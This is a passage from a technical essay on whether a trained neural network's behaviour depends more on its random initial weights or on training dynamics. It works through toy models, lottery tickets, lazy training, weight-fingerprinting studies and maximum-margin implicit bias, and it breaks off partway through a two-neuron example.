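# Whether a trained network's behaviour is set by its initial weights or by training dynamics

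## Initial weights, training dynamics and what counts as the same outcome

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Once the designer has chosen the number of neurons and how they connect, the weights alone determine which function the network computes.

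A new network's weights are random numbers. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples. At each step a program works out, for every weight w, how steeply the loss L would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

Here ε is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, estimates the slope from a new small random batch of examples at each step, so every step carries some noise. The finished network depends on both its random initial weights and the procedure that changed them. Researchers disagree about which of the two better explains the network's behaviour. Much of the disagreement comes from using "the start" and "the same result" to mean different things.

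### One step, repeated

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write a whole training run as one operation applied over and over. If θ_0 is the complete list of initial weights and 𝒯 is a single training step, the weights after T steps are

θ_T = 𝒯( … 𝒯( 𝒯(θ_0; ξ_1); ξ_2 ) … ; ξ_T )

The symbols ξ_1 to ξ_T stand for the noise, which comes from the choice of examples in each batch, any random alterations to those examples, and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. The term 𝒯 includes the step size, the loss and any weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, propose the same reading in terms of dynamical systems, which change over time according to a rule. The weight values are the system's state, the update algorithm is its law of motion, and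 the training data are its environment.

In the formula, θ_T depends only on θ_0 once the noise and the rule are fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes the same result in practice: when the random choices of initial weights, data order and image alterations are all fixed, every repeated run produces the same network. In this sense the initial weights trivially decide the outcome, but so do the training dynamics, since changing the step size while keeping θ_0 and the noise the same also changes the outcome. The remaining question is how much, and in what respects, the finished network changes when the initial weights change.

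### The draw, the scale and the seed

"Initialisation" can mean at least two things. One is the draw, the particular random sample of weights a network has before training. The other is the scale, the spread of the distribution those weights were sampled from. Designers leave the draw to chance but choose the scale, which common recipes make smaller for neurons with more inputs.

The scale of the initial weights can determine whether a network trains at all. Stein and Raidl revisit two well-known sets of experiments. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared uniform distributions that differed only in their parameters, and for one type of neuron the test error differed by up to 12%. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues compared bell-shaped distributions that differed in a single parameter, and found a network that trained from one but not the other. Saturation explains part of this. A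 neuron whose input lies on a flat stretch of its nonlinear function barely responds to changes in its weights, so the slopes are close to zero and training hardly changes the weights.

Stein and Raidl conclude that the choice of distribution matters more than the exact values drawn. Their evidence that the distribution matters is stronger than their evidence that the exact values matter less. Both sets of experiments varied the scale, but neither compared the effect of changing the scale with the effect of drawing new values at the same scale. Training can also amplify a tiny change in one initial weight into a measurable difference by the end, which is hard to reconcile with the exact values being unimportant.

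A seed is the number from which a computer's random generator produces its whole sequence of "random" choices. Changing the seed usually changes the draw of initial weights, but it often changes other things as well. In *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), a collection of small language models trained many times over, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the data. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so each seed changes the order of the data and also produces sequences that no other run has seen. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses "seed" to cover both initial weights and data order in its image experiments, but only initial weights in the rest.

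Runs with different seeds sometimes share a source of randomness by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports in its appendix that its training code never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, and the spread between them excludes the effect of data order. A reader who sees a table of results over three seeds can't tell which sources of randomness varied without checking the paper's details.

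### A ball in two valleys

A toy network with a single weight x shows how the initial weight and the training dynamics can both determine the outcome. Its loss is L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum between them at 0. Gradient descent without momentum always moves x downhill. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces x with x − 0.1(x³ − x). The weight converges to +1 if it starts at 0.2 or 1.3, and to −1 if it starts at −0.2.

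The points −1 and +1 are attractors, meaning that nearby states approach them and do not leave. The basin of attraction of +1 is the set of all starts that end there. More precisely, the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* define a point as belonging to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, however small, the moving point eventually enters it and stays. Mathematicians have never settled on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compares several and sets two requirements. The starts that lead to the set must have positive measure (roughly, a random start must have some chance of ending there), and no smaller closed set may attract essentially the same starts. A ball placed exactly on the ridge at 0 will stay, but the ridge fails the first requirement because a random start has no chance of hitting it.

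The ball ended at +1 rather than −1 because it started at 0.2, and it moved from 0.2 to +1 because the dynamics carry a whole range of starting points there. These explanations are compatible. Someone who cares which valley the ball is in will say that the starting point decides the outcome, while someone who cares only that it reached a valley will say that the dynamics do.

Even the first answer depends on the rule, though, because a basin is defined by both the landscape and the way the ball moves through it. A ball that starts at 3.5, far up the right-hand slope, moves down to +1 with a step size of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, its first step takes it across the ridge to about −0.44, and it ends at −1.

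Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that the lowest points of a large network's loss often form extended sets of high dimension, more like the flat floor of a trench than the bottom of a bowl. If the toy network has a second weight y that doesn't affect the loss, the slope in the y direction is always zero, so y keeps its initial value throughout training. With weight decay, y shrinks to zero from any initial value. Weight decay can therefore determine whether the finished network retains part of its initial weights, even if the designer added it for other reasons.

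The word "basin" also has a second use in this field. Kwok and colleagues mean by a loss basin a region of low loss within which straight lines between networks stay low. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define for two trained networks A and B of about equal loss as

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

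The barrier is how far the loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other rises above the average loss at the two ends. The barrier between the toy valleys is 1/4, the height of the ridge. A barrier near zero suggests that two networks share a loss basin, but it doesn't show that every start in that region would have led to the same finished network.

### Four ways to be the same

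Whether two runs "came out the same" depends on what one compares.

The strictest standard is identical weights. Two runs meet it when everything about them is identical, noise included, and otherwise almost never.

A slightly weaker standard is identical weights after reordering the neurons. The neurons within a layer have no natural order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the one-line proof for a layer that computes

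Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where w_j and b_j are neuron j's incoming weights and offset, σ is the nonlinear function and a_j holds its outgoing weights. Renumber the neurons and the terms appear in a different order, but the sum is the same for every input x. The weights, read as one long list, are now different; the function is not. The number of such copies is absurdly large. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Which copy a run lands on depends only on its random choices, and it makes no difference to anything the network does.

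Two networks whose raw weights look far apart can turn out to be close once someone aligns their neurons. *Model Merging* (2026) describes connectivity in such cases as something that may be "hidden rather than absent". Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best alignment in their weight-matching problem is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so practical methods look for approximate answers. A good match is therefore informative, but failing to find one may only mean that the search missed it. With some common nonlinear functions, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the network's output unchanged.

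The remaining standards concern behaviour. One requires the same answers on familiar inputs, those that resemble the training data. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and only two runs stood out. The individual answers agreed much less, which average accuracy doesn't show. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. Models this small get many questions wrong, and some of the disagreement is probably guesswork, so stronger models may well agree more.

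The last standard is whether networks behave the same way off-distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those they trained on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, or accept it only if the brackets also nest properly. Training contained no strings like ")(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

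All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, 66 applied the counting rule without exception, 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings as the nesting rule demands, 18 looked only at the first bracket, and many of the others fell in between. The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest influence on which rule a model followed. But even with those settings fixed, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could shift the result by more than 90 percentage points. The experiment shows that models can agree almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still behave in opposite ways on others. The networks were tiny and the task was designed to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often large models split like this.

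Two trained networks can count as the same outcome if they have identical weights, weights that match after their neurons are reordered, the same behaviour on every input, or the same behaviour on familiar inputs. Each standard implies the ones after it but not the ones before it, so two people can compare the same pair of networks and disagree about whether the initial weights mattered. Suppose someone draws random initial weights, makes a copy with the neurons renumbered, and trains both networks by SGD on the same batches. Each step updates corresponding neurons in the same way, so the trained networks are also renumbered copies of each other. The initial weights made a large difference by the first standard but none by the other three.

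Researchers also compare networks internally, by checking whether their middle layers respond similarly to the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, warns that comparing only outputs or only internal activity gives a partial view. Li and colleagues found, for example, that models following the same nesting rule sometimes did so through different internal mechanisms.

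### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can find out what a factor does by changing it, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the finished models. Kwok and colleagues run about the cleanest version of this experiment. They train a network up to a chosen moment, copy it, add a small disturbance to one copy, and then train both copies with identical noise, so any difference at the end must come from the disturbance. They measure that difference by the distance between the weights, the loss barrier, the barrier after reordering neurons, and the similarity of internal activity. None of these measures directly tests off-distribution behaviour.

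The size of a change to the initial weights matters as much as its kind. A result about slightly changing one weight, redrawing all of them or doubling their scale may not hold for the other two.

The outcome may not divide neatly into a share due to the initial weights and a share due to the data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports on the further training of language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, with only a new final layer starting from random weights. The experiments tested every combination of a set of initial draws and a set of data orders. Varying either factor alone produced nearly as much spread in the scores as varying both. If the two effects simply added, each alone would have produced clearly less. A given draw seems to do well with some data orders and badly with others, in which case no draw is good independently of the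 data order.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses "path dependence" for the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details of training. It lists several properties under that name, including variation between seeds and the lasting effect of early interventions, but says they might vary separately. The four main positions in the debate differ over these kinds of sensitivity. The first is that the initial weights determine behaviour, because training mostly selects or adjusts what the random draw already contained. The second is that training erases the influence of the initial weights, because the training rule leads from very different starting points to much the same result. The third is that the space of solutions determines behaviour: if most of the weight settings that fit the data behave alike, almost any starting point and almost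 any reasonable procedure will find one of them. The fourth is that small disturbances early in training determine behaviour, because the first steps magnify differences too slight for anyone to have chosen or noticed.

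## The case that the initial weights decide

In the following linear model with two weights, the training data allow many solutions, and the initial weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. Because the input's second coordinate is zero, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ at its initial value, like the idle weight y in the two-valley example. Training from initial weights (0, 3) ends at (1, 3), and training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0).

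Both models now fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (0, 1) one outputs 3 and the other outputs 0. Further training on the same example would not bring them closer. In its simplest form, the view that initial weights decide a network's behaviour is that large networks contain many directions like w₂.

### The solution nearest the start

The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. Let the rows of a matrix X hold the training inputs, let y hold the targets, and let w_0 be the initial weights. The slope of the squared error is always a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only move the weights along such combinations. If it reaches zero error, it ends at

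w_∞ = w_0 + X⁺(y − Xw_0)

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which gives the smallest change in the weights that corrects every error. Gradient descent therefore finds the solution nearest its start. To see why, take any other solution. It differs from w_∞ by some vector v that changes no training output, so v is at right angles to every training input, and hence to the whole displacement from w_0 to w_∞. By Pythagoras's theorem the other solution lies further from w_0. SGD ends at the same point, since the slope on a batch is also a combination of training inputs.

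The formula also gives the share of a new prediction that comes from the start. Split a new input x into a part x_∥ that is a combination of training inputs and a remainder x_⊥ at right angles to all of them. The trained model's output is

x_∥ · X⁺y + x_⊥ · w_0

The first term depends only on the data, and the second only on the initial weights. For an input close to the training data, the remainder x_⊥ is small, so all initial weights lead to nearly the same output. Far from the data, the second term can dominate. If the initial weights are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, the draw determines the term's exact value, and its typical size is s times the length of x_⊥. Starting a linear model with all weights at zero removes this term.

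Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) show something similar for a small nonlinear network in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. Each neuron squares its weighted input, and the network outputs the average of the squares. This network, the student, is trained on the outputs of a second network of the same type, the teacher. The student's output depends on its weight matrix W only through the product WᵀW, and rotating the neurons' weight vectors into one another changes W without changing that product. The weights that reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly therefore form a continuous surface, which has 12 dimensions when the student has six neurons and the teacher has three.

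For very small step sizes, the initial draw of weights determines which point on that surface training reaches. Let the matrix ρ hold the overlap (a scaled dot product) between each student neuron and each teacher neuron. Bocchi and colleagues find that, at these step sizes, ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2) stays constant throughout training and identifies the perfect solution closest to the initial weights.

But every point on the surface computes exactly the teacher's function, so the initial draw determines the student's final weights and not its behaviour after training. Unlike in the regression example, the student keeps receiving fresh random inputs that cover every direction, so two perfect solutions cannot disagree on any input. The draw does affect how fast the student learns. In the idealised equations, a student whose neurons all start at right angles to the teacher's never learns. Otherwise, how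 soon the loss falls depends on the neuron that starts best aligned with the teacher's.

### The conserved imbalance

The smallest network with two layers multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, which gives the loss (abx − y)². With x = y = 1, every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, so the solutions form a curve. Under gradient flow, the idealised limit of infinitely small steps and no noise, the weights obey

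da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b

db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes the right-hand sides identical. So a² and b² always change at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its initial value. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the imbalance.

A start at (0.5, 0.5) has imbalance 0 and must end at (1, 1). A start at (2, 0.1) has imbalance 3.99 and ends near (2.06, 0.49), the only solution with positive weights and that imbalance. The solution nearest to this start is slightly different, at about (2.09, 0.48). The rule that training ends at the solution nearest its start is exact for linear regression and only a rough guide elsewhere.

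Both trained networks output x for every input x, so the initial weights again affected the final weights but not the function. The conservation also fails under noise, finite step sizes or weight decay.

### The scale and the lazy regime

Two copies of this small network side by side are enough for the imbalance to change behaviour. Suppose the output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, both a's start at A and both b's at zero, and gradient flow trains the network on one example, the input (1, 2) with target 1. The untrained network outputs zero for every input, whatever A is, but the trained network depends on A. The products (a₁b₁, a₂b₂) end at about (0.20, 0.40) when A is 2 and about (0.007, 0.496) when A is 0.02. On the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs about 0.20 and the second about 0.007, although they began as the same function and trained on the same data.

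When A is 2, the a's hardly move (the larger ends at 2.01), so the network behaves almost exactly like the linear model 2b₁x₁ + 2b₂x₂ and finds the solution that model would. When A is 0.02, a₂ has to grow to about 0.70. The a's and b's then speed up each other's growth, and the pair attached to the larger input becomes much larger than the other pair and produces nearly all of the output.

Researchers call the first kind of training lazy. The weights move so little that a straight-line approximation around the start remains accurate throughout:

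f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Here ∇f(x; θ_0) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight at initialization. In the alternative, the feature-learning regime, these sensitivities change during training, as they did when A was small.

Three papers established this picture. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that, with a suitable scaling, training becomes lazy as the layers become infinitely wide. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach then showed that a suitable choice of scale makes many kinds of model lazy, even without great width. They also found that standard image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and doubted that lazy training explains much of deep learning's success. In 2020 Blake Woodworth and colleagues worked out the effect of scale in models much like the two-copy network. A large initial scale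 leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here (0.2, 0.4), while a tiny one leads to the smallest sum of absolute values, here (0, 0.5), which tends to use few inputs.

The lazy regime looks like the natural home for the claim that the start decides everything, since training barely moves the weights. In very wide networks, though, the draw matters surprisingly little. The approximation is linear in the weights, so the regression result applies, and the trained network computes

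f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

where f_0 is the untrained network's function and K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0) measures how far a step that changes the output on x′ also changes it on x. K is a sum over all the weights. In a very wide network it has so many small terms that it comes out nearly the same for every draw, just as the average of a million dice rolls is nearly always 3.5. The draw can then affect the result only through f_0. What remains of it after training is

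f_0(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f_0(X)

which is the starting function minus the best guess at it from its values on the training inputs. If the designer arranges for the untrained network to output zero everywhere, as in the two-copy example, even that disappears.

The scale of the initial weights can also matter a great deal in ordinary networks. Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 different initial scales and ten seeds at each. They used plain SGD with a small step size, which keeps training close to gradient flow. With batches of 128 images, the networks reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. They chose these settings as a diagnostic, and a well-tuned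 standard recipe closed the gap. Because the results are averaged over seeds, they give no evidence about whether the particular random draw of weights matters.

### Lottery tickets

The best-known argument for the draw itself comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks whose weights happen to have started at values that make training effective. Their procedure for finding one has four steps:

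1. Draw initial weights θ_0 for a full network.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights that ended closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ_0 and train the smaller network from there.

Repeating the cycle and removing a fraction of the remaining weights each time finds smaller subnetworks than removing many weights at once. The surviving connections and their initial values make up a "winning ticket".

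In a network of 266,000 weights trained on handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. To test whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket's connections and gave them new random values. With its original values, the ticket learned 2.51 times faster than these copies and was half a percentage point more accurate. In three small image networks, tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and gained more than three percentage points of accuracy. The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so starting close to their final values does not explain the advantage.

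The effect did not appear in larger networks under their usual training settings. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, a step size of 0.1 produced no winning tickets, and the original initial weights did no better than redrawn ones. Raising the step size gradually from zero at the start of training restored the effect in VGG-19. It helped a deeper network, ResNet-18, only at a smaller step size than the standard one.

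In 2019 Frankle and Carbin, with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, found a more dependable fix called rewinding. They reset the surviving weights to their values from 0.1% to 7% of the way through training, rather than to θ_0. This gave them small subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy, even for ResNet50 on the large ImageNet dataset. So in larger networks, a short period of training had already changed the special values from their initial ones.

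The original lottery ticket results support less than the name suggests. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets consistently across repeated draws of the initial weights, so no full-size draw seemed to lack one. Their control, which gave the pruned network new random weights, put those weights at a disadvantage because the remaining connections had been chosen by training the old ones. The dependence on the draw also appeared mainly after heavy pruning. With up to 80% of its weights removed, VGG-19 could take new random values and still match the full network. The experiments establish that a heavily pruned network needs suitable initial weights to train well. They measured speed and accuracy, not whether full networks from different draws behave differently. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork inside the full one, but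 said they had not tested this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, noted that the field still lacked an agreed experimental setting.

### Initial weights chosen on purpose

Random draws are one way to pick a start. Meta-learning instead searches for initial weights from which a network learns a whole family of tasks quickly. The method that Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used takes a task from the family, applies one training step

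θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

and measures the error of θ′ on held-out examples of that task. It then adjusts the initial weights θ to reduce this error, and repeats the process over thousands of tasks. It also adjusts α, a separate step size for each weight (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry), so the initial weights aren't the only thing it chooses.

Researchers meta-trained 430 networks of four standard kinds. In one test, a network had to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. Guessing would score 5%. The table compares the usual random initialization with the meta-learned one.

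| Kind of network | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM (reads its input in sequence) | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

With meta-learned initial weights, a Transformer that had learned almost nothing from a random start overtook a randomly initialised convolutional network, a design built for images. On another task, learning a logical rule from five labelled objects, all four kinds of network scored between 82% and 86% from meta-learned weights, compared with 64% to 73% from random ones. An earlier study that Bencomo and colleagues describe found that a network with meta-learned initial weights could learn a new linguistic rule from about 100 examples, where the same network otherwise needed about 20,000.

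The failures are at least as good evidence that initial weights can steer behaviour. In one experiment, networks had to learn a remainder function (divide x by m and keep the remainder) from noisy samples. Meta-training used values of m from 1 to 20, and the test used values from 21 to 40. Every kind of network failed badly. With 100 samples, a meta-trained LSTM had a mean squared error of 112.8, while LSTMs that took ten ordinary training steps from random weights reached 21.8. A plot of another LSTM's output shows curves resembling the functions from meta-training, even though the samples clearly indicated a different function, so the initial weights influenced the output more than the data did.

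These networks took a single training step after meta-training, so training had little chance to undo the effect of their initial weights. Those weights were also the product of long optimisation, unlike ordinary random weights. The experiments show how much influence initial weights can have over a trained network, but not how much random ones actually have.

### Token preferences in untrained Transformers

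Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for structure in the random initial weights by feeding untrained Transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and produce). They recorded which token each network gave the highest probability of coming next. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if every token were equally likely to rank first, each would do so for about 0.002% of the sequences. In one network with 1.2 billion weights, built on the design of the language model GPT-2, one token ranked first for 10.2% of the sequences. With a different seed, a different token ranked first, for 6.35%.

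The 10.2% is the highest of the 18 results in the main comparison. In a small network based on another design, LLaMA-2, the leading token came top in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences, and which token led changed with sequence length. In a small GPT-2-style network, the same token led at every length with one seed but not with the other. The preference exceeds chance in every case, but its strength varies greatly with the design.

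The cause lies mainly in the neurons' nonlinear function. Take the common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average whatever the input, and the next layer of random weights turns that shared average into a shared direction. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for two unrelated inputs drawn from a bell curve. After the nonlinear function, the mean is 1/√(2π) and the mean square is 1/2. Unrelated inputs have only the mean in common, so the similarity of their outputs, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, is

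(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified network the similarity rises towards 1 as the network gets deeper, but stays at zero when the nonlinear function treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

Attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, then makes the internal states of different inputs even more similar. With random weights, it does little more than average the positions. Averaging T positions keeps what they share and shrinks what they don't, which raises the similarity to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. Attention layers on their own produced almost no similarity between sequences. In the full network, very different inputs produce internal states that point in nearly the same direction, and the token whose output weights best match that direction tends to be the top prediction.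 In 100 untrained networks, this rule gave the correct top prediction 76% of the time. The random weights set the direction, so changing the seed can change the predicted token.

### Whether the trace survives training

An earlier paper by largely the same group, *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training removes this trace. The researchers fed two networks the same random inputs and selected the output positions with the most extreme average values in both. For each position, they checked whether the two networks ranked the inputs in a similar order. If the agreement exceeded what unrelated random numbers would give, they concluded that the networks had a common origin.

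In one experiment, researchers trained small LLaMA-style networks from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order each time. Each trained network matched its own untrained version, and none matched the untrained networks from other seeds that it was compared with. Since the data and their order were the same, the initial weights must account for the difference.

The group also reports that descendants of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, still matched it after much longer training, on up to 500 billion further tokens. But the comparison was with the released model, which was already trained. It shows that traces of earlier training survive further training, and it can't show that any trace of the initial random weights remained.

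In the small networks, which were compared with their actual initial weights, the trace of those weights is real but tiny. The rank correlation between a trained network and its untrained version was about 0.006. If this is the Kendall correlation used in the test itself, the two versions put a random pair of inputs in the same order about 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the biases as "weak in magnitude".

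A test that pools thousands of inputs can detect a trace of the initial weights that is far too small to change any particular answer. These inputs were also random strings of tokens, unlike anything in the training text, and the regression formula suggests that the initial weights should matter most for such inputs. Even on these inputs, training had replaced nearly all of the original preferences.

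Evidence from meaningful inputs supports the same conclusion, though indirectly. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared language models by the tokens they ranked highest after 250 prompts about facts, code and mathematics. Models of different sizes that shared training data but no weights had an average overlap of 0.48. Models that had been through heavy further training had an average overlap of 0.39 with their originals, and unrelated models averaged 0.22. Shared data produced at least as much similarity as shared weights. But the first two averages each come from only three pairs, and correcting for common vocabulary nearly removes the difference between them. The result also depends on how heavy the further training was, since one model adapted to follow instructions had an overlap of 0.81 with its original.

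Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that models trained on exactly the same data can be told apart by the text they generate, even when they differ only in random seed. Finding out whether the initial weights or the data order is responsible requires experiments that vary the two separately.

In one case, a feature of untrained networks has a clear consequence after training. Trained language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Li and colleagues traced this to the averaging described above. The first position has nothing before it to average with, so its values vary more than those at any later position. When they rescaled the positions to even out this difference and trained a small model, the extra attention to the first token almost disappeared, with little change in how well the model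 predicted text. But untrained Transformers have this feature whatever their seed, so it comes from the architecture rather than the particular random weights. The rescaling also stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment changed more than the starting point.

A trained network can depend heavily on its initial weights without resembling them. The weak trace they leave counts against the version of this case in which training mostly keeps or selects what the random draw already contained, but not against the claim that a different draw would have led to a different network. In the small Transformers that judged strings of brackets, for instance, changing only the initial weights could switch the rule the network learned, although nobody had found either rule in the random weights.

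## The case that training erases the starting point

The initial w₂ kept its influence in the last section's linear model because the model was fitting a number, and training could stop once the number was right. A classifier trained with the usual logistic loss has no such stopping point. Suppose the same model labels inputs positive or negative by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is again (1, 0), labelled positive. The logistic loss for a positive example with output z is log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows and never reaches zero, so gradient descent raises w₁ without limit. The other weight still doesn't move, but its effect on the label shrinks relative to that of w₁.

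A model that starts at (0, −3) initially outputs −3 for the new input (1, 1), so it labels the input negative. With a step size of 1, w₁ passes 3 after 21 steps, and from then on the label is positive, as it would have been if the model had started at (0, 3).

### The maximum-margin theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem applies whenever a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes. It covers the logistic loss and others with a similar exponential tail, any step size below a certain limit, and any starting point. After t steps the weights are

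w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while log t grows without limit, so the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ. The boundary at right angles to ŵ has the maximum margin, meaning it lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

The argument runs in four steps:

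1. On separable data the loss can always fall further, so gradient descent drives the weights to infinity.
2. An example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its output grows. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the slope.
3. Late updates are therefore combinations of those nearest examples, and they eventually outweigh any finite initial weights.
4. A direction built from the nearest examples in this way satisfies the conditions for the maximum margin.

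The loss contains no term for the margin, so the preference comes from the training rule. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias of the optimiser.

Convergence to the limit can be very slow, though. The error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. In the example above, the input (0.1, 1) also ends up with a positive label, but only once w₁ passes 30, which takes about ten trillion steps. The input (0, 1) lies exactly on the final boundary, and its output stays at −3 forever. The initial weights remain in ρ(t), and they affect inputs near the boundary for longest. Soudry and colleagues found that an image classifier also improved slowly. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

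Separable classification differs from regression because of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that regression has a set of finite solutions at which training can stop, while separable classification has none, so only the direction of the weights can converge.

The result also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) studies a family of methods that each measure the size of a step differently, and finds that each tends towards a margin measured in its own way. Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, missed the usual maximum-margin solution on a simple dataset even after two million passes. For a related method, AdaGrad, Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that the limit can depend on the starting point, which it does not under plain gradient descent in this setting.

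### Several candidates in a deep network

A weaker result holds for deep networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero, qualify if they have no offsets. Once gradient flow has classified every training example correctly, the direction of the weights θ tends to a KKT point of this problem:

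minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_n f(x_n; θ) ≥ 1 for every example n

where y_n is +1 or −1 and f is the network's output. A KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies conditions that every optimum must satisfy. In the linear problem only the optimum satisfies them. A deep network can have many KKT points, and some are not optima at all, just as a flat spot on a landscape need not be the bottom of a valley.

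Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, worked out when the stronger result, convergence to the global optimum of the margin problem, still holds. It holds for fully connected linear networks of any depth, so depth alone doesn't prevent it. But in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, gradient flow from random initial weights has a positive probability, on some datasets, of tending to a point that isn't even a local optimum.

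A network with two neurons is enough to show how the initial weights can determine which solution training reaches. Suppose the training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled positive, and each neuron contributes v · max(0, w · x) to the output.

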